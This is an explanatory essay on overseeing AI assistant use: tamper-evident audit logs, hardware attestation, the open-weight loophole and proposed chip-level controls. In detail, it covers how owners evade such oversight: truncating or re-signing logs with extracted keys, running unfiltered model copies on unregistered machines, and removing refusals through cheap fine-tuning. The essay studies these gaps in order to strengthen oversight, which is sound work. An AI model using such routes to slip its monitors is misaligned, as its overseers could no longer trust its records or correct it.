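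A stolen key can be revoked only if somebody notices the theft. Google can spot a shared factory key when it turns up on thousands of phones, but if a laptop's owner extracted its key and used it only to sign that laptop's reports, the reports would look the same as before. DDRop and Mior involve no stolen key, so there is no theft to notice. If a theft is discovered, the auditor also has to decide how far to trust earlier logs signed with the same key, which may be genuine up to some unknown date.

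Chip makers can build hardware that resists physical attack. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for AI in embedded devices (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). AMD says they protect critical information against sophisticated physical attacks, so it evidently accepts that some customers need physical protection that SEV-SNP lacks. However, these are specialised parts, not laptop or phone processors.

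Open chip designs let outsiders see how the root of trust works instead of taking the maker's word for it. Independent experts can then look for mistakes before an attacker finds them. OpenTitan is an open design for a separate security chip, which the non-profit company lowRISC develops with Google and other partners. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started in 2022, is also open. It is a smaller block that a maker builds into a larger processor to measure the processor's firmware and hold its identity key.

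A dedicated block can also keep its keys out of main memory, where TEE.fail found Intel's keys. But reading a design does not prove that the factory followed it, and somebody still has to certify each chip's key. An open signing block also would not have been enough to stop DDRop or Mior, which corrupted the measurement being signed without attacking the signing key.

All these repairs assume that attackers can't forge signatures. Commonly used signatures rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could forge signatures without opening a machine or stealing a key.

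Android's new root uses ECDSA, an older kind of signature. Google plans to add a key for ML-DSA, one of the newer post-quantum standards designed to resist quantum attack, but has not given a date. Phones with factory keys could not move to ML-DSA.

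## What forward-secure logs protect when they are read late

If the laptop's attestation key signs a whole week of log entries, an owner who extracts it on Friday can re-sign Monday's entries. Signatures from a single key are therefore weak support for premise 4, that nobody can alter or drop entries unnoticed before the audit. In the late 1990s, cryptographers proposed having the logger replace its key after every entry and destroy the old one, so that someone who extracts the key on Friday can't use it to re-sign Monday's entries.

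### A new key for every entry

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can recompute the tag to check whether the message has changed. MACs are much faster to compute than signatures, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

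Forward integrity means that an attacker who obtains the current key still cannot alter earlier entries without detection. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced the idea for audit logs in a 1997 technical report. They formalized it in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) and constructed MACs that provide it. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) described a method that requires little computation and stops an attacker from reading entries made before the attack, or from changing or destroying them undetected.

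The laptop assistant is in the same position as an electronic wallet used as an example in Schneier and Kelsey's earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The wallet holds a bank's secrets but stays in a customer's pocket. Its casing keeps most attackers out, and if one gets through, the log should make that obvious when the bank next inspects the wallet.

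On the first Monday, the laptop generates a random key K₁ and sends it, encrypted, to the auditor. When the logger writes entry number *i*, with text Lᵢ, it computes three values:

Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁, Lᵢ)

Tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, Yᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

Then it erases Kᵢ. Yᵢ is the entry's link in the hash chain and Tᵢ is its tag. Nobody can feasibly invert the hash function H, so Kᵢ₊₁ does not reveal Kᵢ. The auditor, who has K₁, can derive all the keys in order. The full scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Kᵢ, which keeps old entries private if someone takes the machine.

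The laptop has to contact the auditor only at the start and at the audit. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a courier could carry the opening messages on diskettes, or people could read about 22 digits over the telephone.

### A takeover at entry 700

Suppose the logger writes 1,000 entries, spread evenly over the seven days of the week. Late on Friday, the owner takes control of the logger just before it writes entry 700 and finds K₇₀₀ in memory. The owner can hash K₇₀₀ to compute K₇₀₁ and every later key, but cannot compute K₆₉₉.

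Now the owner wants to replace the text of entry 350. The new text gives a different Y₃₅₀, which changes every link after it. To make entries 350 to 699 pass the auditor's check, the owner needs 350 new tags but has none of the keys to compute them. On Monday the auditor derives the keys from K₁ and finds that the tags stop matching at entry 350. Deleting entry 350 and moving the later entries up fails too, because the auditor would then check the old entry 351 with K₃₅₀.

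However, the auditor has to check every tag, a point the original papers left in some doubt. Schneier and Kelsey treat a correct tag on the last link as covering all previous entries. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, show that this is unsafe after a takeover. The owner could change entry 350, recompute the chain up to entry 1,000, and use K₁₀₀₀ to put a valid tag on the end. The chain would be consistent and the last tag correct. Only the old tags on entries 350 to 699 would be wrong, and an auditor who skipped them would miss the change.

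The auditor can't trust entries 700 to 1,000, because the owner had the key for each of them and could have written anything. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after a takeover. The auditor also may not be able to tell from the log when the takeover happened, which is a more awkward problem. If the owner leaves the first 699 entries alone and invents the rest, all 1,000 tags match.

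On a server, the log may contain evidence of the takeover itself. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) assumes an intruder who breaks in and then gains full control of the machine. The log records the intruder's first steps as system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. These are the entries an investigator most wants to see. The paper's logger, Nitro, tags each one immediately, before the intruder can interfere, so the intruder can't remove them unnoticed.

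With administrator rights, the owner of a laptop running an ordinary logging program could read K₁ on the first morning without breaking in. The takeover would then date from entry 1, leaving no earlier entries to protect. Keeping a copy of the machine's memory from Monday would have the same effect, because the scheme depends on erased keys being really gone. Without protected hardware, then, the scheme is useful mainly against an owner who behaves honestly until Friday and then wants to change an entry from Wednesday. Schneier and Kelsey include this case among their applications, describing a computer run by a marginally trusted person who may later want to rewrite history.

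### When the end of the log is missing

After taking over at entry 700, the owner may want to hide entry 660. Altering it would leave a wrong tag, but the owner can delete everything from entry 660 onward, and the remaining 659 entries will all have correct tags. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic because the entries just before a takeover are often incriminating.

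K₆₆₀ no longer exists, so the owner can't continue the log from there, and it stops on Friday. It also lacks a closing record. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logger closes a log by writing a special entry and then erasing its last key, and the owner has no key to write that entry at position 660.

Schneier and Kelsey expect the trusted machine to notice the deletion at the next contact, but Ma and Tsudik object that it can't do so unless it knows how many entries to expect. The missing closing record on the laptop is a warning, but a crash or a flat battery could also cause it. An auditor who treated every unclosed log as tampering would therefore accuse some honest owners, while accepting every such log would give dishonest owners an easy excuse.

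Deleting the whole log is harder to explain away, because the auditor received K₁ on the first Monday and so knows a log must exist.

Ma and Tsudik address truncation with an aggregate tag, a single running tag for the whole log. The logger combines each new entry's MAC with the running tag and erases the previous value. To pass off the first 659 entries as the complete log, the owner would need the running tag as it stood after entry 659, which the logger erased when it wrote entry 660.

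This fails if the owner can find an old running tag. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier system, KennyLoggings, that stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder can delete recent entries and put an old tag back. QuickLog2 stores no old tags, but if a single entry is changed, the whole batch fails and the auditor cannot tell which entry it was. Nitro occasionally saves an encrypted copy of its running tag. An intruder cannot use these copies, but an auditor can use them to find the last saved point up to which the entries are intact.

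With any of these MAC-based designs, an auditor who holds the starting key could also fabricate a log that incriminates the owner. Ma and Tsudik offer a second version that uses signatures, in which the laptop keeps a changing secret key and everyone else needs only a public one. On a laptop with a 1.73 GHz processor, the fastest of three variants took 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and about 21 seconds to verify 10,000. However, *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) reports that Hartung found attacks that recover the secret key in two variants of this type of signature, and it advises against using those variants.

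Counting entries is a simpler remedy. In Bellare and Yee's design, the logger ends each period with an entry that gives the number of entries in that period. But an owner can delete the last few periods along with their counts, and Ma and Tsudik rate the design as vulnerable to truncation. The count has to be kept where the owner can't reset it, such as in a hardware counter that only goes up. If the counter stood at 699 when the owner took over and the log has 659 entries, 40 are missing.

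The logger could also write entries at a fixed rate, so that the auditor knows how many to expect. At one entry a minute, a full week would have 10,080 entries. Ma and Tsudik note that real events are unevenly spaced and that a fixed rate uses the machine inefficiently. It would also suit a laptop poorly, because a laptop is asleep for much of the week and writes nothing then.

The remaining remedy is to regularly send a hash of the log to someone else, who can later tell if the log has been shortened. But the laptop needs a connection to send each hash.

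### Altered, cut, withheld and never written

An entry can be wrong or absent for four reasons, and cryptography helps with them to very different degrees.

| What happened | What the auditor finds | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered: someone changed the entry after the logger wrote it | Wrong tags | A tag on each entry, if the change came from someone without that entry's key |
| Cut: someone deleted the entry | From the middle, wrong tags after the gap; from the end, a shorter log with correct tags | The hash chain for the middle; an aggregate tag, a protected counter or an outside commitment for the end |
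| Withheld: the entry still exists, but the owner does not hand it over | An absent log, or one that stops early | A counter or an outside commitment, which shows that something is missing but not what |
| Never written: the request produced no entry | Nothing unusual | Nothing in the log |

An auditor cannot tell from the log whether its last entries were withheld or deleted, though a court or an employer might still be able to obtain withheld entries. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, so they suggest write-once storage, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

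The last row in the table is a failure of premise 3, which even a perfect log cannot expose. *Agent Flight Recorder*, by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), describes a logger for AI agents that use tools. Each entry can include the action the model proposed, any safety filter's verdict, the policy version in force, and the command that actually ran. An auditor of the laptop would want most of this. But the designers state that they do not aim for completeness, because the recorder can guarantee only the integrity of what reaches it.

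Entries can also disappear without any attacker. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests in which programs made system calls faster than some loggers could handle. QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its entries. The researchers then added their own cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger with no tamper protection, and its losses rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%.

Nitro lost at most 2.2% in the same tests because its designers built the logging and the cryptography together. Each processor core tags its own entries, so the cores do not wait for one another. Entries are also much shorter, averaging 24 bytes in one test compared with 850 for Linux's standard logger. Nitro runs in the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for adding small, pre-checked programs without rebuilding the kernel. Zhao and colleagues report that it performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems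 under stress.

An assistant that writes 1,000 entries a week is far below these loads. An auditor who wanted a record of every system call on the laptop, perhaps to look for other programs using the model, might well reach them. Accidental losses would then complicate the audit, because the tags can't reveal an entry that the logger drops before tagging it, while an entry dropped afterwards makes an honest owner's log fail the check.

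### How much the upload interval puts at risk

Schneier and Kelsey treat the upload interval as a setting that the designer chooses based on how often attackers are expected to take over the machine. If attackers took it over every minute, the machine would have to send its entries at least once a minute, and would need to be online nearly all the time.

With 1,000 entries spread evenly over the week, the logger writes about 143 a day. If the laptop had uploaded its log every midnight, the auditor would already have entries 1 to 571 when the owner took over late on Friday, and the owner couldn't change or destroy those copies. Entries 572 to 699 would exist only on the laptop, where the owner could destroy them but couldn't alter them unnoticed. If the laptop uploads only once, on the second Monday, the owner can destroy all 699. A longer interval between uploads doesn't weaken the tags,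 but it lets the owner destroy more of the log.

The laptop could send a hash of the latest link instead of the full log. This takes only a few dozen bytes and keeps the owner's requests private. Afterwards the auditor can tell if the owner changes or removes any entry up to that point. If the owner wipes the disk, the auditor can still prove that a log existed but can't read any of it, because the hash doesn't preserve the content.

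*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a service of this type for devices that connect irregularly. The device sends a hash and a timestamp for each entry to a trusted "log notary", which might be the manufacturer or a regulator. A chain like Schneier and Kelsey's protects entries that the device hasn't yet sent. At the end of each hour, the notary combines the hashes into one value and keeps extra data that can later be used to locate a change in the log to within a second. This takes about 8 KB per device per hour, or 1.3 MB for a week, however many entries there are. A single server handled about 700,000 entries per second.

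The notary also issues receipts, so when two machines interact, the second can later prove that the first logged the event, even if the first machine's log disappears. This works well for a smart lock or a factory line. But when someone types a question into a laptop, the only other party is the owner, who would not volunteer a receipt for a request they wanted to hide.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines could also record one another's latest links. A machine could then rewrite its own history unnoticed only by altering the others' logs too. This might help an office with many laptops on a local network, even while its internet connection was down. It would add little protection if one person owned all the machines.

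Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to frequent commitments. Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches and publish a hash of each batch on a public blockchain. If an agent produces one entry a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of activity uncommitted, and batches of 1,000 leave up to about 17 minutes. Using measured processing costs and assumed fees, they project that committing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. On the device, recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so 1,000 entries would need half a megabyte. Most of their test data was synthetic, although they replayed 38 actions from a real coding agent.

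None of these services can help the laptop during its week offline. The closest published design for that situation is *Aegon*, by Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026), a protocol for AI agents that read licensed articles on Android phones. For each article, the phone signs a receipt with a key in StrongBox, a tamper-resistant chip separate from the main processor. While offline, the phone encrypts and stores the receipts, and it later submits them in batches of up to 100. A company acting as broker checks the key's certificates, rejects phones with unlocked bootloaders, and discards duplicates.

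The broker also rejects receipts with timestamps more than seven days old. This limit stops owners from holding back records indefinitely, but it can also exclude honest owners' records. Although the laptop's 1,000 entries would fit into ten batches, the broker would refuse the entries from Monday morning if the owner reconnected the following Monday evening.

Aegon's receipts have no sequence number in their published format, so the remaining receipts don't show when one is missing. The broker issues a licence for each article beforehand, so it could compare its licences with the receipts it gets back, but nobody outside the laptop has a comparable list of the owner's requests. Aegon is also still a design. Baskaran and colleagues set targets, such as signing 95% of receipts within 100 milliseconds in StrongBox, and leave the measurements for a later paper.

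### Transparency logs need a witness

A transparency log relies on outsiders remembering what the log looked like, rather than on changing keys. The log's operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing every entry, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is among 1,000, the operator supplies about ten other hashes, which anyone can use to recompute the root. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a 2013 internet standard for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Cloudflare's log for WhatsApp's private AI service likewise lets outsiders check which software Meta has registered.

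A Merkle tree contains no secret, so its operator can delete an entry, build a new tree from the rest, and get a root that is just as valid. Only someone who kept the old root can detect the deletion. The operator could also maintain two versions and show each to a different auditor, and the auditors would find out only by comparing roots. A transparency log therefore needs a witness, an independent party that receives the roots as they appear.

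Bindschaedler and colleagues tested both problems on a log of 10,000 entries. They edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the last entry because no later hash depended on that entry. Adding Merkle roots for completed batches revealed every change. They also created a second, internally consistent version of the log at each position. The chain and the Merkle roots detected none of these versions, but comparison with the published roots detected all ten.

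The second test matches the laptop more closely. Anyone who controls the machine can recompute a plain hash chain after an edit, so a capable owner would leave a consistent second version with no broken links. Only a copy of the root kept outside the machine can expose the edit.

During the offline week, a Merkle tree on the laptop would therefore add little, because no witness could receive its roots. A key-evolving log protects earlier entries all week without outside help. After the upload, the auditor, who holds K₁, could rewrite the log, although a root published on Monday would let others detect the change. Aegon uses a Merkle tree this way for its central ledger, which outside auditors can check. But Baskaran and colleagues say that everyone has to trust the broker, which holds the signing key and maintains the ledger.

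Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several options for the witness and conclude that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. They recommend a blockchain when organisations in dispute have no intermediary they both trust. The laptop's auditor is known from the first Monday, so a blockchain seems unnecessary.

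### What protected hardware adds to a log

A TEE can hide the current key from an owner with administrator rights. It can also hold a counter that the owner can't roll back, and use attestation to show which logging program used the key. The owner then can't forge tags directly, and the log is no longer necessarily compromised from entry 1.

EmLog was an early attempt to put a logger in the TEE of a small device. Shepherd and colleagues built it with Arm TrustZone on a development board with a 1.2 GHz processor. Ordinary programs send their log entries to a trusted application in the secure world. The application gives each entry a MAC, groups the entries into blocks, signs each block, and encrypts the blocks for storage. A signature took about 20 milliseconds and a MAC took 0.06 milliseconds, so signing blocks instead of individual entries saves a lot of time.

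EmLog processed 430 to 625 entries per second, so it could process the laptop's week of entries in under three seconds. It generally stayed within the recommended limit of 1 MB each for its working memory and stack, though its largest configuration needed 2 MB. Stored logs took up about five times as much space as unprotected ones. These demands are modest, and a logger fits easily in a phone's small secure memory, unlike a language model.

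The designers had to choose how many blocks to hold in memory before saving them. Saving is slow, at about 116 milliseconds for a block of 100 entries, so larger groups are more efficient. But if the power fails, the device loses every unsaved entry, up to 5,000 in the largest group they tested. For the laptop, that would be the entire week. An owner who wanted to lose a few hours of log could let the battery run out, and a group that large would let them lose more.

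Saved blocks are also vulnerable. The tested version of EmLog stores them on the normal world's file system, where the owner can't read or alter them but can delete them. Shepherd and colleagues count EmLog as resistant to truncation because it keeps few new blocks in memory, but they note that deletion is hard to prevent without write-once storage. If the owner deleted the last block, the auditor would need a counter or some other evidence that it had existed.

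Protecting the keys also does not ensure that the entries are true. EmLog receives its entries from the normal world and is not designed to protect them once an attacker controls the kernel there. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limit for a separate hardware security module, a device built to guard keys. Before logging begins, the module generates a long random sequence of key material, and investigators receive a copy. They can use it to authenticate the log from start-up until an attacker gains full control, as long as the module's secrets are not exposed. After the attacker gains control, they decide what the software outside the module writes. Preventing this would require running the model and the filter in the protected area too, which phones and PCs cannot yet readily do.

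If someone breaks the TEE, as researchers have done repeatedly with server chips, the damage to the log depends on which keys were still inside. With Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an owner who extracts the current key on Friday gets K₇₀₀ and its successors. Earlier entries stay protected because only the auditor still has the earlier keys. From that point on, the counter and the assurance about which program wrote the entries can no longer be relied on.

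Unlike the simple scheme, EmLog derives its keys from a permanent root key on the device. It uses the root key to derive an intermediate key for each group of blocks, then uses that key to derive the keys for blocks and single entries. Someone who steals only a block key can forge the rest of that group but not the next one, whereas in the simple scheme a stolen key exposes everything after it. But someone who steals the root key can derive every key the device has ever used. If they also have the signing key, which doesn't change either, they could rewrite the log from the beginning.

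An auditor who later discovers that a chip was broken can still rely on log copies received before the break, because nothing the owner does to the chip can change them. Aegon also continues to accept receipts that the broker verified before Google revoked the phone's key, including any that a thief submitted before anyone noticed the theft. If a laptop uploads only once, on the second Monday, the auditor has no earlier copy to compare and has to rely solely on the keys having been erased.

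## Open-weight models on machines outside the scheme

A log covers only the machine that wrote it, even if every tag is intact. If the laptop's assistant runs an open-weight model, the owner can run an unfiltered copy on a home desktop and ask it the forbidden questions. The laptop's 400 entries will still pass every check, because the laptop worked as intended.

The main objection to overseeing open-weight models through attestation is that the same weights can also run on a machine that reports nothing. A participating machine can prove that it complied, but the auditor has no reason to suspect that the second machine exists.

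### What a clean report is worth

Let U mean that the owner used an unfiltered copy elsewhere, and let R be the laptop's clean report. Bayes' rule gives the auditor's odds after reading the report:

P(U | R) / P(not U | R) = [P(R | U) / P(R | not U)] × [P(U) / P(not U)]

The laptop sends the same report whether or not the owner keeps a second copy, so the first bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. If five owners in a hundred keep a second copy, then so do five in a hundred of those with clean reports. The log could even mislead a reader slightly, because an owner who takes forbidden questions to the desktop leaves none for the laptop to block. The three blocked requests in this log are therefore, if anything, weak evidence against a second copy.

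A missing report is informative only if the auditor expected one. The auditor will know by Monday evening if the laptop fails to upload its log, but won't expect a log from the desktop, because nobody registered it. To notice every missing report, the auditor would need a list of every machine that can run the model, which for a small model includes a great many ordinary PCs. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

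Withholding a decryption key from unapproved machines works only if the weights are secret. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attempt to standardise the key-withholding method, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, whose public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

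### Twenty mechanisms, rated for hosted models

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy gives some idea of how much oversight depends on a provider. It rates six monitoring, seven verification and seven enforcement mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on academic papers and the documentation of the four big providers. A mechanism is rated "currently deployable" if a provider already runs the underlying technology, whether or not that technology would satisfy a regulator.

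Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person then rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. They agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when larger disagreements were weighted more heavily and 0.53 unweighted. Seven items are too few for either figure to mean much, and Ansari warns against relying on them, so the ratings are best read as one person's careful judgement.

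Ansari rates TEE attestation of a model's answers as near-term, about two to three years from use, but this rating applies to data centres, not to phones and PCs. Cloud companies already sell the necessary hardware, but none of the four providers lets customers of its model service check such an attestation. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology.

The taxonomy also distinguishes who might want to defeat each mechanism: developers, deployers (who run the model for others), users and fine-tuners (who retrain it), each at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, 17 are inadequate and the other three (TEE attestation, signatures on the model's tool calls, and rate limits) offer partial protection.

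Ansari's main explanation is that a state-level deployer runs the model on its own machines, beyond the reach of a provider's filters, records and quotas. The owner of the desktop also runs the model on their own machine, but without a state's resources. Ansari does not rate this case separately, but concludes that an open-weight model on an unconnected consumer machine has "no shared monitoring substrate at all".

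Fine-tuning can also remove refusals that the developer trained into the model. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Ansari points out that safeguards outside the weights can survive fine-tuning. A provider can still screen a retrained model with a separate filter and suspend the customer. On a desktop, however, the owner controls the surrounding software as well as the weights.

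Attestation is more useful against fine-tuning than filters are, because the retrained model's new hash appears in the report. But a fine-tuner who wants to hide the change can run the model on a machine outside the scheme. For this case, Ansari relies instead on governing the hardware.

### Moving the control into the chip

If the owner controls all the software, a restriction has to be built into the processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines hardware-enabled mechanisms as ways of advancing AI policy goals through functions built into the hardware. Some need new chips, while others could use features that chips already have. The best known is offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows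 down until its operator obtains another licence. The chip needs no connection in between, so the mechanism would still work on a machine kept offline for a week.

An earlier companion paper, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rates 20 mechanisms of this kind on the same scale. The ones most relevant to the desktop are these:

| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
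| Location check by signal delay | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software |
| Tamper-resistant count of operations | Show how much a chip has computed | Requires R&D |
| TEE attestation for AI chips, to a regulator's standard | Show which software or test ran | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Disable a chip without a valid licence | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval by several parties | Block a training run until all have signed | Speculative |

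Source: Ansari

Parts of these designs exist. NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, checks its firmware at start-up, and counts operations, although its counters were meant for debugging, not for use against a hostile owner. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence. The enforcement designs themselves are still proposals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each of which would disable the circuits around it if its licence ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

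Another proposal, FlexHEG, puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor what goes in and out. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* lists rules it might enforce, such as requiring a valid licence for computations of a certain size and encrypting any weights that leave the chip. FlexHEG's developers are confident that some version is feasible, but say that making it secure enough needs more research. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes the enforcement mechanisms in this field as mostly policy proposals rather than chip designs that anyone could build.

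Rules based on the size of a computation would also fail to cover a model run on a desktop computer. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 16 billion. Four hundred answers of 500 tokens each would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a large data-centre GPU can do in a few seconds. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about three billion times as many.

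The Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming law, is a US anti-smuggling bill that concerns chips rather than models. It would require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have ended up in forbidden countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress is negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December 2026.

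Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, explains one way to check a chip's location in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted device near the chips sends each one a cryptographic challenge. If the answer comes back within 10 microseconds, the chip is at most about a mile away, because light travels only 3 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if Nvidia can meet them, a chip in the correct building can still run any model.

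### Chips that accept only approved models

A GPU that refused to load unapproved models would deal with the desktop more directly. A forum post from August 2026, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, suggests that each model carry a safety certificate, much as a website carries one for encryption. NVIDIA's driver would check the certificate before loading the model. The post also reports a proof of concept, built on AMD's SEV-SNP because NVIDIA's driver is closed to outsiders.

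The post acknowledges an important difference between websites and models. Engineers can tell whether a connection is encrypted, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is safe. The post therefore suggests certifying that the model is the developer's unaltered version, which would keep the developer's trained refusals in place and exclude retrained copies.

A GPU check that allows only approved models would still let the desktop run the laptop's model without the separate filter program, because the model is an approved original. To require the filter too, the chip would have to approve all the software that handles a request, much as an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. A check on GPUs would also do little about small models, which can run on a PC's main processor, though more slowly.

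A proposal on the blog andrekramermsc would have chips compute a checksum of a model's weights and run the model only if those weights are openly published. This would prevent secret models, but it would favour open-weight models, including copies run on desktop computers.

Some chips can run only one model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the company Taalas, which builds a single model permanently into each chip. Its chips generate about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. They are designed for speed, and nobody has to use one to run a model that also works on ordinary chips.

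### Chips already sold

These restrictions would not cover most of the hardware people own now. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms started today, it would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. The estimate concerns AI chips for data centres, and no comparable plan exists for home computers.

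Gomes accepts that older chips will stay outside any such scheme for years but argues that it could still work, because rules for new chips would cover a growing share of all computing. Gomes compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer without scrapping every old refrigerator at once.

The comparison is less reassuring for small models. Unlike an old refrigerator, whose yearly damage doesn't grow, an old GPU can run better models as they are released. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. By the time restricted chips became common, today's unrestricted chips could be running much more capable models than they can now.

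### Objections to restricted chips

The most basic objection is that people should decide what their own computers do. A customer who dislikes a hosted model's filter can switch providers, but a restriction in the chip applies to everything its owner runs for as long as they keep the machine. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers critics of Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would both know where all the AI chips are. Alexander argues that this would mostly mean inspections, paperwork and higher costs for a small number of powerful companies.

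O'Gara and colleagues also want to limit such mechanisms to frontier AI development. They note that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. This is a good answer to worried PC owners, but only because it excludes their machines. Extending the rules to home computers would close the gap in premise 5 but make the objection apply in full again. For small open-weight models, none of these proposals avoids both problems.

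Critics can also point to the history of copy protection, including the Blu-ray software that failed to meet its security goals on PCs with Intel's SGX. The comparison is imperfect because once somebody breaks the protection on a film, everyone can have a copy. A restricted chip instead limits running a model that people have already copied, so breaking one machine's protection removes the restriction only on that machine, unless the method is easy to repeat.

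Some restrictions of this kind have held up well. A commenter on the GPU proposal observes that nobody has published a jailbreak for a recent iPhone running a recent operating system. Gomes notes that the United States failed to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s because software is so easy to copy. Gomes prefers to intervene on chips because controls on physical goods have worked better.

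Control over the chips would give their makers, and any government that could direct them, a great deal of power. NVIDIA designs most frontier AI chips and TSMC makes them. A critic in the discussion of *one implementation of regulatory gpu restrictions* compares licensed GPUs to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that let the authorities decrypt calls. The critic adds that whoever issues the licences could shut down critical infrastructure, and that systems kept offline for security could not renew their licences. Offline licences would largely solve the renewal problem, but not the risk of shutdowns.

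Proponents would divide the power. Petrie suggests a chip could require cryptographic consent from several parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for an open-source design that outsiders can audit for back doors. Gomes adds public logs of every enforcement action, rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and open standards so that no single company controls the checks. These conditions are sensible, but Ansari found no prototype of the joint approval system for training runs and no settled answer to what happens when one party fails to respond. Ansari also expects many states to reject remote shutdown for political reasons.

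Open research would suffer if chips accepted only original models, because researchers and hobbyists constantly retrain published ones for harmless purposes. The proposal in the forum post would exempt all but the most dangerous models. Somebody would then have to decide which models are dangerous, and the chip would have to recognise retrained versions of them, which all have different hashes. The scheme may also raise a constitutional issue in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends free-speech protections in any system that licenses them.

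Gomes wants hardware controls so that weights can stay open, and proposes lighter rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with an authority, and the most capable models would run only as attested single copies. Gomes says that retraining a model to remove its refusals takes negligible computing power, so the rule on large training runs would not cover it. The single-copy rule is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights.

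NVIDIA has little commercial reason to build restrictions that would reduce the use of its chips. In July 2026, it and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. The US government isn't pressing for such restrictions either. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models exempts American companies' open-weight models.

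### What voluntary attestation can still prove

Attestation remains useful when the party running an open model wants to prove its conduct to someone else. Tinfoil, for example, hosts open-weight models on attested NVIDIA GPUs, and a commenter on the GPU proposal describes using Tinfoil for a private conversation with Kimi K3. The same kind of evidence could show customers that a filter screens each request, as in Jin and colleagues' design.

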